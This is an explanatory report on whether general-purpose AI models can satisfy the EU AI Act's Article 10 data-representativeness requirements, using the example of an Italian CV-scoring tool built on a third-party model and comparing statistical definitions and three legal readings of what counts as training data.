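# Can general-purpose AI models meet requirements that data represent the setting of use?

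## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning those with a stated purpose in a listed category such as hiring, credit or medical devices. Article 10 governs the data used to train, validate and test these systems. The current text, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also take into account, to the extent that purpose requires, the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of use.

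This is easy to picture for a product with one purpose and one population. A company that wants to sell Portuguese hospitals a program for reading chest X-rays can collect X-rays from those hospitals, train on some, test on the rest and keep records of both. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained once by one company, largely on text from the web. Other companies then build it into products for countries and purposes that nobody may have considered during training. People disagree about whether such a model can meet a requirement like Article 10, and about which company would have to meet it.

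The mismatch arises partly because Article 10 is older than the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and the Council and the Parliament added that chapter later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a research note on the law's timetable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar mismatch with AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), because Article 10 presumes a finite data set that someone can put in order before the system goes into use, while agents keep handling new data afterwards.

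### How a model becomes a product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the several stages of making a general-purpose model. Developers first gather and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pretrain the model. A language model learns to predict the next fragment of a text, and nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the correct answer. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal parts affect one another. Pretraining runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers are unlikely to repeat the process for one customer's job market.

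Later training is smaller in scale and more targeted. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a chosen data set, such as a large collection of radiology images. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct.

GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a general-purpose system, a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software and serves many purposes. Other companies can build products on the same model, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model over the internet and receive an answer. A company that uses the model this way never holds its weights or sees its training data.

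Under the Act's definitions, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the firm that trains the model and the firm that builds a product on it are both "providers". In this report, the model developer is the firm that trains and releases the general-purpose model, and the system provider is the firm that builds a product for a stated purpose and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses the product in its own work. The intended purpose, against which the data are assessed under Article 10, is the use that the system provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use.

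The same definitions distinguish kinds of data by their use. Developers use training data to set the model's weights. Validation data help them tune the learning process, for instance by showing when a model has begun to memorise its examples instead of learning the pattern in them. Testing data provide an independent check, before the system reaches the market, that it performs as expected. Input data are what the system receives in operation, such as a person's CV.

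These differences matter because too little Italian in the training data may cause the system to handle Italian badly, while too little in the testing data may mean that nobody discovers the problem before launch.

### A hiring tool in Italy

The rest of the discussion uses one example, in which a software company sells Italian employers a tool that scores job applicants. The tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, accessed over the internet, and the software company does not train the model further. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked through a design of this kind with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their tool extracts the relevant facts from CVs and job descriptions, turns them into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each candidate against the job and produces a ranked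 shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision.

| Role | In the example | Data at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company that trains the model and sells access to it | Pretraining data, data for later training, the developer's own tests |
| System provider | The software company that writes the model's instructions, sets the scoring criteria and sells the tool | Sample CVs and job descriptions for trying out and testing the tool, with target scores to compare against |
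| Deployer | The Italian employer whose recruiters use the tool | Real applications, the tool's scores, records of whom the employer hired |

One organisation can hold two of these roles. In Punzi and colleagues' version, the bank is the system provider and its human resources department is the deployer. The applicants hold none of these roles, though they supply the input data and are affected by the result.

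The developer's layer is by far the largest. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, while a system provider's test set might hold a few hundred CVs. Anthropic's sources include Common Crawl (a public repository of web pages), pages from its own crawler, licensed collections, printed texts, conversations from users who allowed it, and text written by other AI models.

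In the example, nobody trains a model on Italian job applications. The software company may try several wordings of its instructions on sample CVs and keep the one that works best. The CVs then serve almost the same purpose as validation data, but the model's weights don't change. The guiding questions that Punzi and colleagues wrote for Article 10 therefore concern only the testing data. One is whether the testing data represent the real context of use. Another is whether the provider has assumed that similar qualifications from different countries and school systems are equivalent, which matters in Italy because universities there give final degree marks out of 110. Whether a company that builds on someone else's trained model may confine itself to the testing data is an important legal question.

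The tool would almost certainly count as high-risk. The law firm Mayer Brown reports in *EU AI Act News* (2026) that the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 classify automated tools that filter and rank candidates as high-risk when the scores are the main input to the decision. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for listed uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. Mayer Brown adds that for systems already in service on those dates, the duties generally begin only if the design later changes significantly.

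An amending law of 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the deadlines back to these dates, partly because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that would give companies a recognised way to comply. The European Parliament notes that by October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still preparing the rest. The software company therefore has about a year to prepare, and as of October it had no harmonised standard on data to follow.

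### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Arguments about general-purpose models and representative data tend to treat three questions as one: whether the data can be representative, whether anyone can show that they are, and whether representativeness matters if the system works well. A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

Whether the data *can* represent a setting depends on what is in them and what the setting is like. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) reports that about 0.11% of the two trillion pretraining tokens for Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, were Italian, or roughly 2.2 billion tokens. It also describes an Italian-built model with about 1.14 trillion Italian tokens, some 500 times as many. Llama 2 had a data gap, a shortage of material from one language, and the Italian model shows that a developer can do much to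 fill such a gap. But neither figure is enough to tell whether the data represent the hiring tool's setting, because Italian news articles and forum posts differ from applications for a nursing job in Bari, and a trillion tokens of the former may contain very little of the latter.

A developer could have excellent Italian data but not disclose enough for anyone else to tell. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 openly released models, or groups of models, against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two met the criterion for the language make-up of the pretraining data. Llama 2 was one of them, but its successor, Llama 3.1, did not meet it. The 14 most open entries, which came with training code and enough information to reproduce the data, all missed it too, though an outsider with enough computing power could at least count the languages in their data.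 Outsiders cannot do this for the other 27. The audit did not cover closed models that customers can reach only through an API, which are the harder case for a hiring tool.

For closed models, the main public evidence is the training summary that the Act obliges developers to publish. Anthropic's summary lists English, Chinese, French and Spanish among the languages with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean among those with lower volumes. It gives no shares and does not mention Italian, so a system provider in Milan could not tell from it whether the training data included much Italian or hardly any. Such gaps are fairly typical. AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*, which by December 2026 listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. The lab gave the summaries for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's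 Claude Fable 5.1 a D+ for usefulness. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), it complains, for example, that most developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody can look up which pages were included.

None of this shows that the data are unrepresentative, and the lack of proof is not necessarily the system provider's fault. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) points out that the Act does not require a downstream company to document a web-scale corpus item by item.

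Gaps in the data may not matter if the system works well for the people it is used on. An applicant in Bari has an interest in a fair and accurate score, and if she gets one, the share of Italian in the training data is of no concern to her. A performance gap is a measured difference in how well the system works for different groups, languages or places. A data gap does not automatically produce one, because models can apply much of what they learn in one language to another. The two often seem to occur together, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that performance tends to decline in languages with less training data. How large the differences are in current models, and whether the data cause them, are empirical questions.

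Good performance alone would not settle the legal problem, because the Act treats accuracy separately, in Article 15, and a provider has to satisfy both articles. Someone also has to establish that the tool works well, and the only way to do so before launch is to test it on cases that resemble the ones it will handle. If the software company tested it on 300 applications from engineering graduates in Milan, a high score would be very weak evidence of how well it works for care workers applying in Calabria. Representative data is therefore still needed for testing, but in a far smaller amount, which this time the software company can collect.

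## What it means for data to represent a setting

Suppose the software company plans to collect 300 applications for its test. About 80% of the people who apply to its customers trained in Italy, 15% trained elsewhere in the European Union and 5% trained outside it (invented figures). The 300 could contain the three groups in those proportions, or 100 people from each, or mostly Italian-trained applicants with a few from the other groups. Someone could reasonably call any of these samples representative, but the company would learn different things from each.

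Statisticians have complained about the word "representative" for decades. William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued its uses in four papers in 1979 and 1980, and *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) lists five of them. Writers have used the word simply to praise a sample, or to mean a sample drawn without selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, or a sample that includes every subpopulation, though not necessarily in proportion. Praise gives the reader no information about the sample, and a typical application is little use for finding out how the tool treats unusual ones. "Without selective forces" describes how someone drew the sample, not what it contains. A random draw of 300 applications would include 15 from people trained outside the EU on average, but a particular draw might include only eight.

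The two remaining meanings, a miniature of the population and the inclusion of every subpopulation, both describe what the data contain. Work on fairness in machine learning has added two more demands. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) reports that some researchers call data representative when each group of users supplies the same number of cases, ideally enough for accurate predictions about everyone. Equal numbers don't guarantee enough cases, because the groups can all be equally small.

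| Sense | Requirement | 300 test applications (trained in Italy / elsewhere in the EU / outside it) |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionality | Each group has the same share as in the setting | 240 / 45 / 15 |
| Coverage | Every relevant kind of case appears | 280 / 10 / 10 would do |
| Equal numbers | Each group has the same count | 100 / 100 / 100 |
| Sufficiency | Each group has enough cases for an accurate result | Impossible with 300 if each group needs 150 |

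Suppose the tool scores 90% of the Italian-trained applicants correctly, 80% of those trained elsewhere in the EU and only 50% of the rest. In the proportional sample, its overall accuracy would be about 86.5%, which is the right forecast for the average applicant. But that sample would include only 15 people from the worst-served group, and a reader who saw only the average would probably not notice them. The equal sample would give a misleading average of about 73%, but much better evidence that the tool works poorly for people trained outside the EU.

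People who work on AI data use "representative" in different senses. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) read 108 papers that introduced data sets at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. About 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to the miniature. In *From Bias to Accountability*, Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues (2025) apply the AI Act to geographic data. They define representation bias as a mismatch between subgroups' shares in the data and in the real world, which is a failure of proportionality. A draft European standard, CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, is meant to supply metrics for representativeness, and a company's position could depend a good deal on which sense those metrics capture.

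The choice also affects how well a model works. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained linear regressions, a simple kind of model, to predict Californians' incomes from nine characteristics, such as age, education and working hours. They trained one model on a miniature of the state, which had the right proportions of 54 combinations of age, sex and race. They trained another on a coverage sample of the same size, about 31,000 people, which deliberately favoured people unlike most others in the data. The miniature gave better predictions for other Californians, with a mean squared error of 0.79 against 0.83. In the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the coverage sample gave better results in 41 of the 50 places, and performance was about 4% better on average. The coverage sample also reduced the disparities in predictions between White residents, who make up 62% of the Californian data, and Native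 Americans, who make up 0.9%.

These differences are small and come from a very simple kind of model, and large language models may behave differently. Still, the experiment resembles the situation of a model developer who doesn't know where customers will use the model. Broad coverage looks like the better choice for that developer, although a miniature of one place is better for a model that will be used there.

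### Representative of whom, and in which respects

*What does it mean to be "representative"?* (Rudolph, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) points out, about medical research, that calling a sample representative is meaningless without saying which population it represents. For the hiring tool, the relevant population is the people who will apply for the jobs that the tool's customers advertise, not all Italians or the Italian workforce. The company can't observe these applicants yet. This is a particular problem for proportionality, because nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown (*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, 2021). The company can use past applications as a stand-in, assuming that next year's applicants will be similar. Coverage is easier to check, because the company needs to know only which kinds of applicant to expect,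 not how common each kind is.

Someone has to write that list, however. Chasalow and Levy explain why a sample cannot match its population on every variable at once, an old ideal they trace to the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær in the 1890s. Nobody can check every variable, and the sample would also have to match every combination of variables. Combining Italy's 20 regions with ten occupations, five age bands and two sexes gives 2,000 kinds of applicant, so a test set of 300 would miss at least 1,700 of them.

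Any workable definition therefore depends on which features are chosen. *Sample representation in the social sciences* defends the view that a representative sample is one balanced on all *relevant* features. For the hiring tool, these are features that could plausibly change how well it scores people, such as occupation, country of training, and the CV's layout and language, but not blood type. The company will have to argue for its list, and someone who thinks the list should include career breaks can dispute the result even if they accept all the company's figures.

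A larger data set is not necessarily more representative. Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, describe a 1998 Dutch survey in which a second month of interviewing raised the response rate from 47.2% to 59.7%. In the full sample, 15.0% of people had at least one parent born abroad. Among respondents, the figure was 12.9% after one month and 12.5% after two, so the second month made the respondents slightly less representative by this measure. The interviewers had mostly reached more of the kinds of people they were already reaching. Web data could easily have the same problem, since a developer who collects twice as many pages will mostly get more text from the kinds of people who already write a lot online.

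### One data set for many settings

Proportionality has a mathematical limit when the same data must serve two different settings. The limit is easiest to state with the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. For each category, take the difference between its shares in the two distributions, ignoring the sign. Add up the differences and halve the sum:

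d(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The result ranges from 0, when the two mixes are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. It equals the fraction of cases that would have to change to turn one mix into the other.

Suppose that at one of the tool's customers, a software firm with a staff clinic, 80% of applicants are office workers and 20% are care workers. At another, a chain of care homes, the shares are 20% and 80%. The distance between the two settings is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. Now take any data set D that is supposed to represent both. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through D can't be shorter than the direct route:

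d(P, Q) ≤ d(P, D) + d(D, Q)

The two distances on the right must add up to at least 0.6, so at least one is 0.3 or more. In general, if two settings are a distance d apart, any data set is at least d/2 away from one of them. An even mix of office and care workers is 0.3 from each setting, the minimum. A data set that matches the software firm perfectly is 0.6 away from the care homes.

The limit gets worse with more settings. If there are 24 settings, one for each official language of the EU, and each contains only documents in its own language, then at least one language must make up 1/24 or less of any data set. The data set is therefore at least 23/24, or about 0.96, away from that language's setting. Collecting more data doesn't lower this limit, because the distance depends only on each language's share.

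Coverage and sufficiency depend on counts, so no such limit applies to them. A data set of a million cases can include 10,000 from each of a hundred groups, even though each group supplies only 1% of the data. Llama 2's training data show how much the two kinds of measure can differ. They included 2.2 billion Italian tokens, but these were such a small share of the total that the data's distance from an all-Italian setting was at least 0.9989, almost the maximum.

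Whether a count is enough depends on the task and on how much the cases vary. It may also depend on how the model handles the group. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that a group's share of the training data is crucial to the model's results for that group in some cases and makes no difference in others. In a small data set, a small share is also very few people. For example, 1% of the 300 test applications is three people.

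### Reweighting and effective sample size

If a data set has the wrong proportions, the person analysing it can often correct them afterwards by counting some cases more heavily than others. The usual weight for a case is its group's share in the setting divided by its share in the data. The price is precision, because the result comes to depend on a few heavily weighted cases. Statisticians express the price as an effective sample size:

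effective size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Roughly, this is how many cases with the right proportions would give an equally precise average.

If 1,000 of 100,000 cases (1%) come from a group that makes up half of the setting, weighting the data to match the setting gives each of those 1,000 a weight of 0.50 ÷ 0.01 = 50. Each of the other 99,000 gets 0.50 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.505. The weights add up to 100,000, and their squares add up to about 2,525,000, nearly all of it from the 1,000 cases. The effective size is 100,000² ÷ 2,525,000, or about 3,960.

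The reweighted data have an effective size of 3,960 cases, only about 4% of their nominal size, but that may still be enough for many purposes. Another 1,000 cases from the scarce group would raise the effective size to about 7,800, while adding any number of cases from the majority alone could not raise it above 4,000.

In a small test, reweighting gives the company most of the benefits of both equal and proportional samples. It can collect 100 applications from each of its three groups, which gives decent evidence about each, and then weight the results by 2.4, 0.45 and 0.15 to restore the real proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%. With the accuracy figures used earlier, the weighted average is again 86.5%. The effective sample size for that average drops from 300 to about 150, but the test includes 100 people trained outside the EU instead of the 15 in a proportional sample.

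Reweighting can't supply missing cases, because any weight applied to zero cases gives zero. Rudolph and colleagues discuss a trial of the antiviral drug molnupiravir, in which 6.8% of treated patients were hospitalized or died, compared with 9.7% of those on placebo. All the participants were unvaccinated, and vaccination plausibly changes the size of the benefit, so no reweighting of the trial could give the benefit for everyone recently infected. Reweighting therefore works only if the sample includes the relevant kinds of cases and the data record every feature that both matters to the result and differs between the sample and the setting. For example, a company that didn't record where its test applicants had trained couldn't weight them by country of training.

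Reweighting training data also requires access to the data, which a company using a closed model through an API doesn't have. The effective size is only a rough guide for training, because the formula describes the precision of an average, not what a model learns from each example.

### When the right answer changes

So far the settings have differed only in who appears in them. Machine learning researchers call this covariate shift. If x is the information the tool receives about an applicant and y is the correct score, the distribution of x changes while the relation between x and y stays the same. For example, the company might test its tool on engineers in Milan and sell it to care homes in Calabria. If an identical application deserves an identical score in both places, the two settings differ only in how common each kind of application is, and coverage and reweighting can deal with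 that difference.

In concept shift, the relation between x and y changes, so the same x calls for a different y. A final grade of 1.0 is the best possible in Germany and close to failing on the American four-point scale. Suppose a company trains a scoring model on American applications that list grades without naming the country, and then uses it on German ones. The training data include many applications with a 1.0, nearly all with low scores. Reweighting can make those records count fifty times as much, but their scores stay low. Pooling American and German records in equal numbers doesn't help either. If the applications don't show which country a grade comes from, the model has to treat a 1.0 the same way in both cases, and the best compromise is a middling score that is too low for the German applicants and too high for the American ones.

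Including the setting in the model's input solves this problem. "1.0 in Germany" and "1.0 in the United States" are different inputs, each with its own right answer, so once the country is part of the input x, the concept shift becomes a covariate shift. The data then need to cover both countries, but not in any particular proportion. This is especially easy with a general-purpose model, because a system provider can put the information in the instructions. For example, the provider can state that the applicants studied in Italy, where degree marks are out of 110. The provider can even explain a rule that was not in the training data.

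This works only for differences that someone has noticed and can put into words. Recruiters in Calabria may read a two-year gap in a care worker's CV differently from recruiters in Milan, without anyone having written this down. If the software company doesn't know about the difference, it can't mention it in the instructions, and the model may or may not have learned it from its training data. Test applications from Calabria would reveal the problem if people who know the local jobs set the target scores. If staff in Milan set them, the target scores would be wrong even though the applications came from Calabria.

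How well data represent a setting can also change over time. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand's view that the usual assumption, that future cases will resemble the data behind a model, is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". They also describe a dispute from the 1880s, when American life insurers charged Black customers the standard premium for two-thirds of the standard benefit and defended this with mortality figures from the 1870 census and other sources. Campaigners against the practice, who began to win anti-discrimination laws in northern states in 1884, replied that death rates recorded so soon after slavery might not hold in the future, and that equal treatment was a matter of right even if the figures were accurate.

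Both replies apply to hiring. The customers' past hiring decisions are a convenient source of target scores, but they reflect old job requirements and, quite possibly, old prejudices. A test set could match today's applicants in every relevant respect and still reward the tool for repeating those decisions.

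## What the law requires of the data

Article 10 of the AI Act does not define "representative", which could mean proportionality, coverage, equal numbers or sufficiency. A company has to work out from the surrounding words which of them the law requires. The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the article in July 2026, changing paragraphs 1 and 6 and deleting paragraph 5, whose rules on using sensitive data to detect bias are now in Article 4a. Paragraphs 2, 3 and 4, which contain nearly all the substance, kept their 2024 wording.

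### "Sufficiently representative"

Under paragraph 3, training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also be complete and error-free "to the best extent possible". The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". Its requirement was impossible to meet if taken literally, because no large data set is free of errors.

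The phrase "to the best extent possible" applies only to errors and completeness. If the software company's test CVs contain some wrongly copied dates, the company can argue that it corrected all the mistakes it could reasonably find. But the data have to be sufficiently representative however hard that is to achieve. If the CVs include no care workers because care homes refused to share any applications, the company must still find some applications from care workers or stop selling the tool for care jobs.

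The Act gives no number for "sufficiently". The next sentence of paragraph 3 gives a little guidance by requiring appropriate statistical properties, where applicable, for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. This counts against making the sample purely proportional to the applicants. In a proportional sample of 300 applications, only 15 come from people trained outside the EU. If the tool scores about half of those 15 correctly, its true accuracy for the group could be from roughly 25% to 75%. With 100 people from the group, the range narrows to roughly 40% to 60%. Punzi and colleagues ask whether the test sample is large enough for statistically significant results within each group of interest, and a sample that exactly matches the applicants' proportions could fail that check.

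Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, presents a definition from international standards work that goes much further. It treats training data as representative if their size, distribution and composition are enough to produce a model that works acceptably for the target population. If the model scores Italian applicants well enough, its training data were representative, whatever they contained, and nobody needs to count Italian tokens. That would make Article 10 much easier to meet with a good general-purpose model, but the article would then add little to the separate accuracy requirement in Article 15. The definition can't work for testing data, because the company would be reasoning in a circle, using the test to show that the tool works and the tool's good results to show that the test was representative.

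The data must have all these qualities "in view of the intended purpose", so whether a data set complies depends on what the system is for. Test applications that are adequate for a tool sold only to engineering firms in Lombardy may be inadequate for one sold throughout Italy. A model developer can't certify its pretraining data once for all its customers, because their purposes differ.

### Combinations, settings and gaps

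The last sentence of paragraph 3 allows a provider to meet these standards with a combination of data sets. Suppose the company has 150 applications from engineers in Milan and 150 from care workers in Calabria. Neither set represents all the people who apply to its customers, but the two together might.

The permission to combine data sets could be very useful with general-purpose models, because it seems to let a provider add a small local data set to a huge general one. Whether that helps depends on the meaning of "representative". For example, 10,000 Italian job applications might contain ten million tokens, about one millionth of a training set of ten trillion tokens. Adding them would hardly change the proportions of the data, so it would do almost nothing to meet a proportional standard. But it could help a great deal under a coverage or sufficiency standard, because the combined data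 would include thousands of documents of the right kind. The permission is therefore another reason to doubt that the law requires proportionality.

The text does not expressly stop a provider from counting the job applications it uses for testing towards the representativeness of its training data, or the reverse, but doing so would defeat the purpose of the requirement. A model learns nothing from a few hundred CVs used only for testing, and ten trillion training tokens don't show how well the tool works. It seems safer to combine only data that serve the same function.

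Paragraph 4 requires the data to take into account the setting of use, which can be geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional. The Act does not define these terms. For the hiring tool, Italian degree marks out of 110 are presumably a geographical feature. The contextual setting might be a public-sector competition with fixed rules or an ordinary private vacancy. The behavioural setting could include applicants' habit of having an AI model write their CVs. The functional setting could include whether recruiters use the scores only to decide which applications to read first or never open the low-scoring ones.

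"Take into account" is looser than "represent", and "to the extent required" loosens it further. A tool that only checks whether each applicant has attached a copy of a driving licence needs to reflect very little about the Calabrian job market, while one that judges the quality of their work experience needs to reflect much more. The provider first decides how much is needed, but an authority can later disagree.

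Paragraph 2 lists practices for finding such problems, including an assessment of whether enough suitable data are available. Point (h) requires the provider to identify data gaps and shortcomings that prevent compliance, and to work out how to address them. The 2021 proposal covered "any possible" gaps, which no provider could have listed in full. The current version covers only gaps that prevent compliance with the Act as a whole, not just Article 10. If the company has no test applications from people trained outside the EU, it can't show that the tool is accurate for them, and that alone makes the gap relevant. It could address the gap by collecting such applications, or by stating in the instructions that the tool is not for scoring these applicants.

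Punzi and colleagues apply the same paragraph to the decision not to train at all, which they treat as a design choice that the company has to justify. They ask whether a company that uses a language model without fine-tuning checked if enough data existed for an alternative design that would have allowed fine-tuning, and whether it documented its reasons.

Recitals, which form the Act's explanatory preamble, are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 67 extends the quality criteria to labels, which Article 10(3) doesn't mention. For the hiring tool, the labels are the target scores, so a well-chosen sample of applications would still fall short if those scores were assigned carelessly or with prejudice. The recital also mentions feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its future inputs. If the tool's scores influence whom employers hire, and the company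 later uses those hiring decisions as target scores, the tool will seem more accurate than it is.

The recital also lets a provider rely on third parties that offer certified compliance services, including checks of data governance and of training, validation and testing practices. In principle, an auditor could inspect a developer's pretraining data and vouch for them without the software company seeing the data, but the auditor would still need to know the company's intended purpose.

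### The presumption for local data

Under Article 42(1), as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the relevant requirements of Article 10(4) if its provider has trained and tested it on data reflecting the specific setting in which it is meant to be used. For example, the provider of a chest X-ray program meant for Portuguese hospitals could rely on this presumption if it had trained and tested the program on images from those hospitals. Anyone who thought that the program ignored some local feature would then have to show that it did.

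The shortcut covers only paragraph 4, so the provider still has to show that the data are sufficiently representative under paragraph 3. It also requires local data for both training and testing. The company tests the hiring tool on Italian applications but doesn't train it, so the tool probably can't qualify unless the Italian web pages in the pretraining data count as reflecting the setting of hiring in Italy, which would be a generous interpretation. A tool that doesn't qualify can still be legal, but the company has to prove compliance with paragraph 4 in some other way.

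### Does pretraining data count as "training data"?

These rules are reasonably clear for the software company's 300 test applications, but much less clear for the trillions of tokens on which another company trained the model.

The definition of training data in Article 3(29) can be read to include or exclude the data used to pretrain the hiring tool's model. It covers data used to train an AI system by "fitting its learnable parameters". The hiring tool's only learnable parameters are the model's weights, which the developer fitted to the pretraining data, so those data seem to count. But the definition concerns the training of an AI *system*, and under recital 97 a model is not a system until someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The hiring tool did not exist when the developer trained the model. The definition could therefore cover only training done on or for the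 finished system, and the hiring tool has had none.

#### The broad reading

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that Article 10(2)(b) can be read as covering personal data used to train the model, as well as data collected for fine-tuning, though its argument does not address representativeness. The provision requires providers to deal with the origin of their data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, takes the view that an organisation using a model may have to assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, if the model retains personal data. For this assessment, deployers need information about the data's sources from the system provider, who in turn depends on the developer for it.

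Article 3(29) gives a single definition of training data for the whole Act, so pretraining data that count as training data in paragraph 2 should also count in paragraphs 3 and 4. The argument is weaker for those two paragraphs, however, because a good reason for requiring disclosure does not automatically justify requiring a certain quality. A developer can pass on information about where its data came from, but if the data contain no Italian job applications, passing on that information will not add any.

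The wording of paragraph 1 gives the broad reading some independent support. The paragraph covers high-risk systems that use techniques involving the training of "AI models", and the hiring tool depends on a trained model. It requires the data sets to meet the criteria "whenever such data sets are used", without limiting this to use by the system provider. The European Commission's summary of Article 10, which is not legally binding, applies the requirements to all data sets used in high-risk systems.

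Excluding pretraining data from the requirements would also reward companies for using training data that they can't inspect. Suppose one company trains a small scoring model on 50,000 Italian applications, while its competitor rents a general-purpose model trained on the web. The first company would have to answer for all its training examples and the competitor for none, although the competitor probably knows far less about what its model learned.

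Under the broad reading, the software company behind the hiring tool must be able to show that the pretraining data are relevant and sufficiently representative for scoring applicants in Italy. It can't show this from the developer's public summary if the summary doesn't mention Italian. The company would need detailed help from the developer, a certificate from an auditor or a definition like Smith's, under which good performance proves that the data were good enough.

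#### The narrow reading

*Governance-as-Code* starts from who controls which data. It divides the data behind a generative product into three layers and assigns different checks to each:

- For the foundation model, the company only verifies that the developer's public training summary exists and that software can read it.
- For fine-tuning and alignment data, the company records the source of each example, who labelled it and which quality filters were applied.
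- For the documents that the system looks up while it is running, the company keeps track of each version and logs what the model received with each request.

This division is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to do the impossible, but its legal basis mostly concerns documentation. The paper relies on Article 11, which requires a general description of the training data, and on Articles 25 and 53, which divide responsibilities between the companies involved. These provisions support the conclusion that the software company need not document every web page in the pretraining data. They don't establish that pretraining data are exempt from the quality standard in Article 10(3). A company might only have to summarize its supplier's data and still be responsible if those data were unsuitable.

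The narrow reading also doesn't follow the definition in Article 3(29) very closely. Documents that a model looks up in operation are not used to fit its parameters, so they are not training data under the definition. *Governance-as-Code* includes them because they affect the system's behaviour much as training data do. Its example is a credit-advice chatbot whose rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9% after the company rebuilds its document collection, although the weights stay the same. This is a good reason to check such documents. But if the test is influence on behaviour, it is hard to see why pretraining data, which influence it most, should be excluded.

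Under the narrow reading, the software company would have very little training data to examine for the hiring tool. It would check that the developer has published a summary. If the tool looked up a customer's hiring guidelines or a list of Italian qualifications, the company would document those too. Most of its work would be on the testing data.

#### The testing-only reading

For high-risk systems developed without "techniques involving the training of AI models", paragraph 6 applies the quality requirements only to the testing data. An example is a program that applies rules written by hand, such as ten points for a nursing degree and five for each year of experience. Such a program has no training data, but its provider still has to test it on suitable cases.

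A company that builds on a trained model without changing the weights could argue that its position is similar. It has no training set of its own, can't alter the developer's, and can meet only the part of Article 10 about testing. The wording leaves some room for this argument. If "not using" describes the development, then the software company's development of the hiring tool involved no training. If it describes the systems, the paragraph doesn't cover the tool, which uses a trained model. The guiding questions from Punzi and colleagues cover only the testing data, so in practice they have the same result as the first reading.

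Unlike a hand-written rule, a language model might contain many hidden biases learned from data, which counts against the analogy. Paragraph 6 excuses providers from examining training data that don't exist, but in the hiring example the data exist and the provider can't see them. EU courts also generally interpret exceptions narrowly, which makes an argument by analogy harder to win. In the argument's favour, a test on the right people should reveal many of the faults that unrepresentative training data would cause, whoever selected the data.

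The testing-only reading could also have the odd effect of adding to a company's duties when it tries to make the model more accurate. If the company fine-tuned the model on 2,000 Italian applications, it would now be training a model, and paragraph 6 would no longer limit the requirements to testing data. The requirements would also cover the 2,000 applications and, if the broad reading is right, the pretraining data.

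The readings also differ on the sample CVs that the company uses to choose its prompt. The Act's definition of validation data includes data for tuning a system's "non-learnable parameters", which could well cover the wording of a prompt. If it does, those CVs would also have to be representative under the broad and narrow readings. They would not have to be under the testing-only reading, even though a prompt chosen using CVs from Milan might work worse for applicants in Calabria.

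| Reading | Data the software company answers for if it only writes instructions | Data it answers for if it fine-tunes on Italian CVs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Pretraining data, sample CVs, testing data | The same, plus the fine-tuning data |
| Narrow | Sample CVs, any documents the tool looks up, testing data; for pretraining data, a check of the developer's summary | The same, plus the fine-tuning data |
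| Testing-only | Testing data | The paragraph 6 argument no longer applies |

The duties for hiring systems don't begin until December 2027, so the courts have not had to choose between the readings. The broad reading seems to fit the words of Articles 3(29) and 10(1) best, since neither article depends on who did the training. It is also the hardest to apply, and a court might well hesitate to adopt it if it meant that nobody could lawfully build a hiring tool on a general-purpose model. Smith's definition would be one way to avoid that result, because pretraining data could then count as training data without anyone having to show that it resembles Italian job applications.

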